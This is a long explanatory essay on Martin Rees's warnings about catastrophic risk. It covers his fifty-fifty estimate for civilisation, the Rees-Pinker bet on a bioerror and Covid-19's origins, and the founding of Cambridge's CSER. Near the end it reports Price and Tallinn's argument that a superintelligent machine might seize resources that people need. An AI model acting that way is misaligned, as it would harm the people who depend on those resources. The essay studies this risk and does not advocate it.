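Nuclear war is the threat with the longest history. Rees recalled in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that President Kennedy put the odds of war at one point in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. Rees compared the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets in the gun. A player would probably survive, but the stakes would have to be astonishingly high to make the game wise. Nobody asked Europeans whether they preferred the risk of nuclear war to a Soviet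 invasion, but Rees wrote that he would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions to prevent a certain invasion of Western Europe.

Some near-misses have been exaggerated in retelling. In one famous story from the Cuban Missile Crisis, the officer Vasily Arkhipov stopped a Soviet submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, accounts of the incident contradict each other, and one historian calls the chance that it would have led to war "exceedingly small". Kennedy's odds were also a personal judgement. Rees's argument doesn't need exact figures, only a real chance of war at the time and the possibility that new superpowers will one day face each other in the same way.

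Nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of molecules, is a much more speculative danger. Tiny machines that copied themselves might multiply without limit and turn all living matter into "grey goo". Park puts the chance at zero. He points out that bacteria already copy themselves, but run out of food before they can consume the Earth. A machine would face the same limit, since it could not build copies of itself from just any material.

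Rees agreed that the odds of grey goo were remote, but argued that the expected loss could still be large. He appealed to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should guide a person's conduct. His argument requires a probability above zero, and Park's point about food is a reason to put it extremely low. Rees could have left grey goo out without weakening the rest of the book.

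The argument about small groups does not apply to environmental damage, which billions of people cause through ordinary life. Rees includes climate change because it is a hazard that humans add to the natural ones. In his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) agreed that population growth, pollution and the loss of species were getting worse, but denied that they put civilisation at risk. He also thought that a catastrophe or two might have to happen before governments took radical action.

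### Natural hazards as a baseline

Rees treats earthquakes, eruptions and asteroids as a baseline because, as he told Braiker in *Q&A*, they threaten us no more than they threatened the Romans or the Neanderthals. In the New Statesman (2014), Rees wrote that an asteroid 300 metres across, falling into the Atlantic, would send huge tsunamis against the American east coast and much of Europe. A smaller asteroid struck Siberia in 1908 and released about 5 megatons. Astronomers can track asteroids and predict impacts, which would give people time to leave the worst-hit areas.

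Humanity's long survival also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts humanity's age at about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. An observation selection effect weakens this reasoning somewhat, since only survivors can make the calculation, but evidence such as craters and the fossil record also points to a low risk.

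No comparable record exists for engineered viruses, so Rees can call this century unusual without claiming that nature has become more violent. The record for civilisations is less comforting than the one for the species. Tickell counts about 30 urban societies since the last ice age, and only ours remains. The others were regional, though, and people elsewhere carried on after they collapsed.

### What the fifty-fifty estimate means

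In the prologue, Rees puts the chance that "our present civilisation on Earth" lasts until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". This estimate concerns civilisation, which people could outlive. "We won't be wiped out", he told Braiker. When Vision asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

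The interviews make a slightly weaker claim than the prologue, because a civilisation can survive a terrible setback. According to McLemee (2018), in *Inside Higher Ed reviews 'On the Future'*, Rees recalled in *On the Future* (2018) that he had given us a 50 per cent chance of reaching 2100 "without a disastrous setback". A large regional nuclear war might count as a disastrous setback even if most of the world carried on. The later wording is easier to defend, but readers who compare the estimate with others need to know which version they are using.

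The figure is a judgement. Rees offered no model or sum of separate risks to support it, although the headline text of *Doom and Gloom by 2100* (Wakefield, 2004) uses the word "calculate". In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Turney (2003) calls the figure "pretty much guesswork" and adds that this is hardly reassuring. A Reuters report from June 2003, cited by the review site Brothers Judd, says Rees put the odds of disaster a century earlier at 20 per cent, which is also a judgement.

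In support of his estimate, Rees told Braiker that he would put the risk at about 50 per cent for nuclear weapons alone. This is surprising because the book is mainly about newer dangers, which should then push the total higher. If nuclear war carried a 50 per cent risk and everything else an independent 20 per cent, the combined risk would be 60 per cent. The phrase "no better than" allows for a total above 50 per cent.

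A 50 per cent risk over the 97 years to 2100 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.7 per cent a year. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* uses an example of 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to roughly 10 per cent in a century. Rees mentions experts who thought the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War was as high as 50 per cent. Spread evenly over 45 years, that would be about 1.5 per cent a year, or 78 per cent over 97 years. Rees's figure would therefore follow from a nuclear risk a little under half the most pessimistic Cold War rate, which is possible, though nobody can confirm it.

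He also told Vision that his odds showed he was "very open-minded" about how the century would turn out, which is a different basis for the number. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times may give even odds on the next toss, and so may someone who has never seen the coin. Rees's number probably combines some evidence about nuclear war with a good deal of uncertainty about everything else.

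Tickell doubted the odds because he had more faith in "human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognised a problem. People can recognise climate change while there is still time to limit it, but they might not recognise the threat of an engineered plague until one had begun. The good sense of most people is also little protection against a danger that one person could cause. It would help more with nuclear weapons, where a few governments make the decisions.

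### How it became a claim about extinction

Many reports misreported the estimate as the chance that humanity would die out. Walker's BBC profile, *Sir Martin Rees* (2003), gave "the human race" a 50/50 chance of surviving another century. King wrote the same of humankind, and Publishers Weekly described the book as a warning that mankind might well become extinct during the century. Rees's own research centre, CSER, later repeated the mistake on its website. Its page *The Economist* (2019) reproduces an introduction to an interview in *The Economist*, which says that Rees put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50 per cent. A widely used online encyclopaedia also makes the mistake.

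Others read him correctly. Tickell quoted the sentence in full, and Turney, New York Press and Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, applied the odds to civilisation. The philosopher A. C. Grayling's reading was somewhere in between. He wrote of humankind's chance of surviving the century "at least without" major catastrophes.

The publishers deserve much of the blame for misreadings of Rees's estimate. According to Tickell, both titles originally ended in a question mark, and the British subtitle was "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Rees complained to Braiker that the American publishers had hyped up the title. The trade description of *Our Final Hour* (2003) applies the odds to "our species". On a 2004 paperback of *Our Final Century*, the question is instead whether civilisation will survive, which fits the estimate much better.

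The chance of extinction can be much lower than the chance of a civilisational setback. If one setback in fifty led to extinction, a 50 per cent chance of a setback would mean a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Rees has not given such a fraction, but he said in a 2018 Undark interview, *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, that our species was most unlikely to be wiped out.

### Later estimates

Two later sets of estimates defined their outcomes more carefully. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The tournament's figures are the median forecasts for each group.

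| Estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive to 2100 | at least 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | about 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | A tenth or more of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
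| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1% |

Rees looks like the most pessimistic of them, but the outcome he considers is also much broader than extinction. The closest comparison is with the forecasts that a tenth of humanity would die, though even that match is loose, since a collapse of trade and government might ruin civilisation while killing fewer people than that, and a plague might kill that many without ruining it. Rees still seems clearly gloomier than both groups of forecasters.

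Ord is probably more pessimistic than Rees about permanent catastrophe. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at only about one in a thousand, whereas Rees thought nuclear weapons alone justified fifty-fifty odds of a setback. The two figures are compatible if survivors would almost always recover. Most of Ord's total comes from other risks, chiefly artificial intelligence (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty).

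All these figures are judgements, including the tournament's. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The sixfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters remained after months of argument, which suggests that the evidence allows for wide disagreement. Rees has not changed his own figure. A later io9 article about him has a section headed "The odds haven't changed", and McLemee found no revision in 2018.

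### The doomsday argument

The book also discusses Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument, that our place in the order of human births is a reason to expect humanity to end early. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, notes that about a tenth of all humans who have ever lived are alive now.

Suppose that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the known dangers suggest a 1 per cent chance of the smaller total. A random human is a thousand times more likely to hold any particular early place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by a thousand gives about 10 to 1, so the chance of an early end rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

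According to Campbell, Rees was not entirely convinced by such arguments but admitted that it was hard to say where they went wrong. One weak point is the choice of whom to count. Rees thought posthumans might develop from us. If they do not count as humans, a low total could simply mean that our descendants had become posthuman. If they do count, the argument needs a reason for treating a person alive today as a random draw from a group that includes them.

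The argument cannot support the fifty-fifty estimate. It concerns the total number of people who will ever live, and an industrial civilisation could fall long before the last person is born.

### Remedies

Rees's proposals follow from his premises, though they are much less developed. He wanted scientists to discuss the risks of their work openly with the public, and he held up as an example the physicists who built the first atomic bombs and later campaigned for arms control. He also hoped for a fairer world with fewer embittered people, which would lower the chance per person in the illustration above but do little about accidents.

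Openness about risks can conflict with safety, because a paper that explains why a virus is dangerous may also help someone make it. Rees favoured regulation, inspection and some control over dangerous research, but he told Braiker that slowing whole areas of science was probably neither feasible nor desirable. Nobody can predict where a discovery will lead. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed energy from the atomic nucleus as "moonshine". Rules would also have to be enforced worldwide, which Rees told Vision would be very hard.

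Park worried about the opposite mistake of being too cautious. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, he argued, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. Science may also one day make it possible to deflect an asteroid. These examples support Morton's view that knowledge strengthens defences. They are a stronger argument against a general slowdown than against limits on a few experiments that could start a pandemic.

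Surveillance is the most troubling proposal. Campbell describes it as Rees's main suggestion, and Turney compares it to surveillance that only police states used to impose. The reasoning is that if one person can cause a catastrophe, the authorities have to watch nearly everyone. But a system that could find every lone plotter could also find every dissident, and it would itself be an existential risk in the hands of a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Watching particular laboratories and sales of DNA would be less dangerous and would cover many of the cases that worry Rees.

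Rees also hoped that people would settle beyond the Earth within 50 or 100 years. He told Braiker that as a scientist he opposed human space flight, because robots were making it less useful, but that as a human being he was in favour. He pictured a few privately financed pioneers, perhaps on Mars. Such a settlement could protect the species only if it could survive without supplies from Earth and, as the reviewer pointed out in Universe Today's *Book Review*, it would do almost nothing for civilisation here.

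That reviewer and Turney both rightly complained that the book offered too few solutions that could guide policy. Rees named things that might help but said little about who should inspect which laboratories, or how much privacy people should give up for how much safety. Campbell wondered whether there might be no solutions. The danger would still be just as real, but a government that accepted every premise in the book would not know what to do first.

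### The cosmic stakes

Rees ends by suggesting that the most crucial place and time since the Big Bang "could be here and now". The Sun will last about another six billion years, longer than life has taken to evolve so far, and life from Earth might spread far beyond the planet. He compares humans to the first animals that crawled onto land, whose destruction would have jeopardized the evolution of every later land animal.

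The claim depends partly on how common intelligent life is. Turney observes that our fate matters little on a cosmic scale if intelligent life has arisen on many planets. But if it has arisen only here, losing it could leave the universe without any minds. Nobody yet knows which is true.

The argument that the stakes are cosmic also requires a permanent loss, in which humanity dies out or loses its long-term prospects for good. A collapse that people recovered from in a thousand years would be terrible for those who lived through it but would hardly matter over six billion years. Rees's fifty-fifty odds do not apply to a permanent loss, and he considered extinction unlikely.

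## The bet with Steven Pinker on a biological catastrophe

In 2002 Rees staked $1,000 on a prediction that by 2020 a case of bioerror or bioterror would have killed a million people. Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* reproduces his account of the wager from *Our Final Hour*. He placed it with Long Bets, a project that the writer Stewart Brand and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly had just launched to make forecasters more accountable. As Wired explained at the time, people tend to remember only the few forecasts that come true. On Long Bets, a sceptic could challenge any grand claim for money, and the terms would stay public.

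Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the other side in 2017, with a stake of $400. He was well known for *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence has declined over history.

### The terms

In the version Pinker accepted, Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The blogger Ostertag reproduces the terms and gives the definition of casualties.

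- **Cause:** Attacks and accidents both count, but natural pandemics do not.
- **Casualties:** The figure comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or "BPHS", presumably a British public health body, whichever is highest. It should ideally include victims who needed hospital treatment and leave out deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly.
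- **Adjudicator:** The Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, decides the result using those bodies' criteria.
- **Money:** Both sides put up the same amount, at least $200 each. The winner's chosen charity receives the stakes and half of the investment income, according to jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*.

The "casualties" condition is much easier to meet than the 2002 condition of a million deaths, because most people hospitalized with an infection survive.

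At equal stakes, someone who only wanted to win money for a favourite charity should take Rees's side only if they thought the event more likely than not. But Rees "fervently hoped to lose", so his stake is a poor guide to his confidence. Pinker also joined late, with about three and a half years left and no catastrophe so far. If the chance of such an event between 2002 and the end of 2020 had been 50 per cent, spread evenly over the period, the remaining chance would have been only about 13 per cent. Pinker therefore had much the better side of an even bet, unless the danger was rising very fast.

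### The two arguments

Rees thought the risk was rising fast. On the site he wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organised terrorists and about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He expected governments to enforce rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug laws. The bet adds a number and a deadline to the argument about small groups in *Our Final Century*.

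Rees added examples in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two men wrote for the *New Statesman*. In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it spread more readily and caused worse disease, and the work proved less difficult than expected. In 2018 a team in Edmonton reported that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus, which implied that others could make smallpox. Hundreds of laboratories already study or modify dangerous pathogens, using small-scale equipment with many innocent uses. Rees argued that rare, extreme events make up most of the total risk, much as one crash can wipe out years of gains in a financial market, and that even one successful attack or accident is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

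Pinker gave five reasons for betting against him:

1. People overestimate the probability of anything they can easily imagine.
2. Audiences take pessimists for serious and responsible people and optimists for naive ones, which rewards gloomy forecasts.
3. Nothing like this had happened before. Pinker listed the Rajneeshee cult, whose members infected 751 people in Oregon in 1984 and killed none, and the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. An anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed another 66.
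4. Few people want senseless destruction, or every city would suffer daily bombings. Even fewer also have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug.
5. Complicated plots go wrong.

The first two points are reasons to distrust alarming forecasts in general, but not evidence about this particular danger. The third is stronger, since a million casualties is more than a thousand times the toll of any case on the list. But the cult used salmonella and the other two cases involved anthrax. Salmonella rarely spreads from person to person, and anthrax almost never does, so these cases are weak evidence of what a contagious virus could do. The influenza pandemic of 1977 is a closer precedent. Its strain was nearly identical to one from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it.

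The points about motive and difficulty are persuasive for terrorism, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures support them. But the bet also covered accidents, and the points hardly apply to those, because accidents happen to skilled people who mean no harm.

Pinker made a wider case against forecasts of catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The book charts long-run gains in health, wealth, safety and education. Pinker blames much of the public's gloom on the news, which reports sudden disasters and misses slow improvement. In a chapter on existential threats, he argues that false alarms do harm, because people who hear that they are doomed in many ways may give up on problems they could solve. He adds that exaggerated fears of weapons helped drive the nuclear arms race and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He treats nuclear war and climate change as serious but solvable problems.

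Rees accepted that the improvements were real but thought they could make people overconfident. He seems right that a steady rise in average life expectancy is little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a century. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases are unlikely but not astronomically so. So they disagreed about how thick the tail is for man-made disease. The long run of failed doomsday predictions is fair evidence for Pinker. An observation selection effect weakens this evidence for predictions of extinction, but not for an event with a million casualties, which billions of people would survive.

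### Covid-19 and the dispute over its origin

Covid-19 met the condition on casualties. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so deaths in the second half of the year alone exceeded one million. If the six months must start with the outbreak, hospital patients bring the total to a million. Health authorities had confirmed about ten million cases by the end of June, and a hospital admission rate of one in ten would have produced a million casualties.

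The result therefore depended on where the virus came from. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. They quickly agreed that Rees would win if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, even if staff had collected it from bats rather than engineered it.

When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought that the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed by email that they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they put off settling. In the New Statesman article that June, they said they were glad to have waited. By then, nobody had found a plausible animal source, and the journalist Nicholas Wade had set out the case for a leak. He reported that the institute had carried out "gain-of-function" experiments, which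 make viruses more transmissible or more dangerous, and that three of its workers had fallen ill in autumn 2019.

Rees and Pinker still thought that most experts favoured an animal origin, and they warned that "our bet may never be settled", because the science was uncertain and the Chinese authorities were deliberately opaque. They saw some comfort in this, since proof of a leak would give the public a villain, and might turn people against science and lead to crippling regulation. They agreed that, whatever had happened in Wuhan, laboratories that handle lethal pathogens needed better security and independent monitoring. They pointed to the British foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007, which began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey.

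### How they settled it

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a way to end the bet. According to Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explains that they took the criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own terms were too vague to settle it.

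The matching Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed with a forecast of 1 per cent and resolved as "No". Pinker therefore won under the rule both men had accepted. No ruling from Long Bets itself has been found.

Ridley had predicted this in *The Spectator* in December 2024 and thought that the wrong man would win. He is not neutral, because he co-wrote a book that argues for taking the laboratory theory seriously. He thinks Covid-19 was exactly the accident that Rees had described. The year before the outbreak, he writes, scientists in Wuhan were party to a plan to insert a furin cleavage site into a rare type of bat virus. A virus of that type with such a site then appeared in the same city. This is suggestive, but the American defence agency that received the proposal turned it down, and nobody has shown that the work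 went ahead.

Ridley's complaint about the rule is easier to accept. The 11 agencies included the Chinese CDC, which was very unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England, which no longer existed. The American CDC and seven of the others had taken no position. None of them had to reach a view, and their silence counted in Pinker's favour. The list also left out intelligence agencies, although two American ones had already favoured a laboratory accident as the explanation.

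Neither man's view of the virus's origin matched the result of the bet. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", though he hoped that nobody would ever find out, for the sake of relations between the United States and China. Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6 but still expected to win. In his letter he accepted Ridley's point that winning the bet "does not resolve the scientific question". He wrote that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, while a scientist should keep adjusting to all the evidence.

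### Official findings since the deadline

Ridley suggested that the incoming Trump administration might open the files and vindicate Rees soon after he had paid. Later findings have not settled whether Rees was right.

The CIA changed its position in January 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, and now thinks a research-related origin more likely than a natural one. It based the change on a fresh analysis of existing intelligence, and it still regards both origins as plausible, according to Fortune (2025). A memo of 17 January 2025 from the National Intelligence Council, which co-ordinates the agencies' joint judgements, shows how they divided. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory theory, quotes its main findings:

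| Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
| Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural contact with an animal | Not given by Hart |

According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the agencies still planned to set up an outside panel of experts to study the question.

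The WHO's advisory group on new pathogens, a panel of 27 experts, published its assessment of COVID's origins on 27 June 2025. It concluded that most of the published evidence supports a jump from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. Health Policy Watch reported that the group could not rule out a laboratory leak. The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) notes that the group found no scientific evidence that the virus was deliberately manipulated in a laboratory and then escaped. But WHO (2025) stated that the group had never received much of the information it needed. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, a 2026 comment article, 23 of the 27 members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin.

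In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, released more documents and described the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact. Çebi Demir (2026), reporting for the Anadolu news agency, points out that the intelligence agencies had reached no definitive conclusion and that nobody had independently verified the documents.

The WHO group relied mainly on published science, while the intelligence agencies also had secret reporting. None of them had the Wuhan laboratory's full records. In a 2023 memo that Hart also quotes, American intelligence officials wrote that evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus, or a close relative, would significantly strengthen the case for a leak. Without such evidence, an animal origin seems somewhat more likely on the published science, but it is reasonable to give a leak a probability well above zero.

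### How far one bet should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how much a single result is worth. Take two views of the danger. On the high-risk view, the chance of a qualifying event between 2002 and the end of 2020 was 50 per cent, the level at which an even bet is fair. On the low-risk view it was 5 per cent. Both figures are only illustrative. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | high risk) / P(result | low risk)

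If such an event definitely happened, the last fraction is 50/5, or 10. A reader who gave the high-risk view a 10 per cent chance started with odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, or 53 per cent. A reader who started at 50 per cent moves to 91 per cent. If no such event happened, the fraction is 50/95, or about 0.53, and the two readers fall to 6 and 34 per cent. If the bet were settled correctly, a win for Rees would therefore be much stronger evidence than a win for Pinker, because the chance of two decades without such an event is at least 50 per cent on either view.

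The rule that actually decided the bet was far less informative. If there were only a 5 per cent chance that two of the listed agencies would confirm a real leak in time, Pinker would win 97.5 per cent of the time on the high-risk view and 99.75 per cent on the low-risk view. His win should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

It makes more sense to ignore the formal result and use one's own estimate of the chance that the virus came from a laboratory. The answer is then the average of the first two rows below, weighted by that estimate.

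| What the reader learns | Started at 10% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifying event certainly happened | 53% | 91% |
| No qualifying event happened | 6% | 34% |
| Pinker won under the agency rule | 9.8% | 49% |
| A leak is 60 per cent likely (Pinker's estimate) | 34% | 68% |
| A leak is 20 per cent likely | 15% | 46% |

The last row moves the two readers' estimates in opposite directions, because a 20 per cent chance of a leak is higher than the first reader expected for the whole period and lower than the second expected.

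These results depend heavily on how far apart the two views are. If the chance of such an event were 25 per cent under the low-risk view, proof of a leak would only double the odds, and the readers would reach 18 and 67 per cent. A forecaster's record over a hundred similar questions would be much better evidence, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build such a record.

The calculation also treats Rees's view as a single claim, although he worried about both accidents and attacks. UnHerd argued in 2021 that if a bioerror had caused Covid-19, people should pay more attention to those who, like Rees, take existential risks seriously. That would be reasonable for accidents. But a leak from Wuhan would have been a mistake by trained staff at a large state laboratory, and we would learn very little from it about whether a lone fanatic could make a plague at home.

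## From the Royal Society to a Cambridge research centre, 2005 to 2026

Rees became President of the Royal Society in December 2005, and for the next five years he could put his warnings to ministers, fellow scientists and a national radio audience. Two years after leaving the post, he helped found a research centre at Cambridge, where younger staff began to study in detail the risks he had described.

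### Warnings from the Royal Society

On 17 January 2007 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock from seven to five minutes to midnight. The Clock is a symbol that the Bulletin's directors set by judgement, and five minutes does not correspond to any probability. They announced the change in Washington and at the Royal Society in London, a joint event that *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007) calls unprecedented. Their main reasons were the world's 27,000 nuclear weapons and climate change, which had never counted towards the setting before, according to Brumfiel's *Doomsday draws two minutes closer* (2007).

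In his statement, Rees still ranked nuclear weapons as the most immediate danger, but he added new technologies in the life sciences. The press paid more attention to Stephen Hawking. The Independent's *Hawking warns* led with his remark that climate change, like nuclear weapons, was among the greatest threats to the world. The Society hosted the London event, but the Bulletin made the decision. Ten years later, when the Clock stood at two and a half minutes to midnight, Rees (2017) argued in *Watching the doomsday clock together* that an interconnected world makes catastrophes faster and more widespread, and he called on scientists to join forces against them.

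In 2008 Rees wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays by 26 academics, edited by Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The editors suggested that a disaster with ten million deaths, or ten trillion dollars of damage, would clearly count as a global catastrophe. That threshold is far below extinction and suits Rees's concerns better than Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk. Much of the foreword is about climate change, which Rees thought unusually hard to govern. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever people emit it, so no country can solve the problem alone, and the worst effects fall on people not yet born.

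The Society's report on geoengineering, which means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to limit warming, followed in September 2009. A working group under John Shepherd, an earth system scientist at Southampton, compared the proposed methods on effectiveness, cost, speed and safety. The group preferred methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air because they deal with the cause of the warming, but these work slowly. Other methods reflect sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. They could cool the planet within a few years and fairly cheaply, but carbon dioxide would go on building up and making the oceans more acidic. If the spraying stopped, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly.

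Shepherd's group recommended about £10 million a year of British research for ten years, alongside deeper cuts in emissions. In his foreword Rees wrote that nothing should divert governments from those cuts, though he expected pressure for a "plan B" if they failed. The group also warned that questions of law, ethics and politics might prove harder than the engineering. A single country could cool the whole planet without asking any other, which raises the same problem of consent that Rees had found in collider experiments. The working group, not Rees, carried out the analysis.

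Rees gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2010 under the title *Scientific Horizons*, and two of the four talks dealt mainly with risk and responsibility. "Surviving the Century" covered population, energy and climate, then turned to the harm that a few people could do through error or terror. In "The Scientific Citizen" he asked scientists to care about how others use their discoveries, much as parents care about grown-up children they no longer control. He said they should refuse dangerous or unethical experiments, encourage good uses of their work, and tell the public about hazards. He thought they could advise on how to respond to those hazards but should not make the decisions, because the choices involved ethics and economics, on which scientists spoke only as citizens.

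These requests add little to the remedies in *Our Final Century*. They depend on each scientist's conscience and the public's willingness to listen. Nobody had the job of working out which hazards mattered most or what might reduce them. A research centre could employ people to do that.

### How the founders met

The philosopher Huw Price brought the founders together. In 2011, when he was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who had built Skype. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people that artificial intelligence was dangerous. In his pessimistic moments, Tallinn said, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease.

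Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalls that he already knew the argument but had never met anyone in the software business who took it so seriously. He also knew Rees, then Master of Trinity, and thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, reports that Price and Rees then arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and that the three agreed to set up a centre during that visit. The founders' accounts all agree that Price made the approaches. Rees had been interested in the subject for three decades, but the idea of a centre did not start with him.

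Tallinn's worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". When the University of Cambridge announced the plan, it set out Price and Tallinn's argument that such a machine may be possible. They reasoned that biology has already produced intelligence within the space of a skull, so the complexity required has a limit, and that computers keep getting more powerful. The machine could harm people without hating them, just as humans are causing gorillas to die out by arranging the environment to suit themselves.

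Price made the case more carefully in his own essay. He argued that human intelligence is a product of accidents and tight biological limits, such as the width of the birth canal and a diet of about 1,000 calories a day, and that it is what lets people control their surroundings. If machines without those limits could control the environment better, people would lose the advantage their position depends on. He answered the objection that computers will never really think by arguing that, whether or not we call it thinking, a machine that runs a furniture factory might seize resources that people need without appreciating philosophy.

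This is a reasonable argument that the danger is possible, but it gives no probability or date. Price conceded that biology might already have reached some maximum, or that researchers might fail to work out how the brain does it. He had seen no strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism, and he claimed no great expertise. He concluded only that some gifted people should spend time on the transition, since nobody could show that it would go well.

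Price noted that Rees paid most attention to biotechnology in his work, and Hebden reports that under Rees's influence the centre soon took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI. At an anniversary panel, Tallinn recalled that the founders also had three different visions for the institution: a centre with close links to the British government, one that would raise the subject's profile worldwide, and one for deep academic research (CSER 2021). The first was probably Rees's, since he had long pressed Cambridge to engage with large policy questions.

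The founders were worried about looking foolish. The day after the University's announcement in November 2012, BBC News ran the headline "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied". Price thought the air of science fiction was itself a danger because it kept serious people away from risks that might be real. He told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Hawking joined, as did leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. Their reputations could make the subject respectable, but forecasts about AI are no more reliable for having the support of eminent physicists or economists.

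### "Denial of Catastrophic Risks"

Rees made the public case for the centre in an editorial in *Science* on 8 March 2013. CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013) reproduces the editorial's opening. Rees wrote that people in rich countries "fret too much about minor hazards of everyday life", such as air crashes, traces of carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation. He argued that they worry too little about events that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened once.

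The editorial then briefly repeated the argument of *Our Final Century* that the main threats now come from people rather than nature, and that the long record of surviving natural hazards is no guide to them. Rees ended with the maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable.

Comparing expected deaths shows why small hazards might get too much attention. Airliner crashes kill several hundred people in a typical year. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people has a higher expected toll, 1,000 deaths a year. These numbers are only an illustration, and they don't measure how far either risk can be reduced. Regulators know how to make aircraft safer, and their attention to safety is much of the reason the death toll is low. Money spent on a rare catastrophe is worth more than money spent on air safety only if someone knows how to make the catastrophe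 less likely or less deadly.

"Denial" was also too strong a word for governments. Britain had published a National Risk Register since 2008, with pandemic influenza near the top. Rees had better grounds to complain that governments neglected dangers with no precedent. He made that complaint in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2014), saying that governments and companies were in denial about new risks that were unlikely but would be catastrophic. He hoped the centre would help to change that.

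Rees was less sure about some of the dangers than the editorial's title suggests. He presented a computer network developing a mind of its own as a science fiction scenario, and asked only whether people should worry about it. A longer version on the website Edge uses nearly the same words. It ends by predicting that desperate efforts to cope with unlikely but catastrophic risks might dominate the political agenda by 2050.

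### From a website to a research staff

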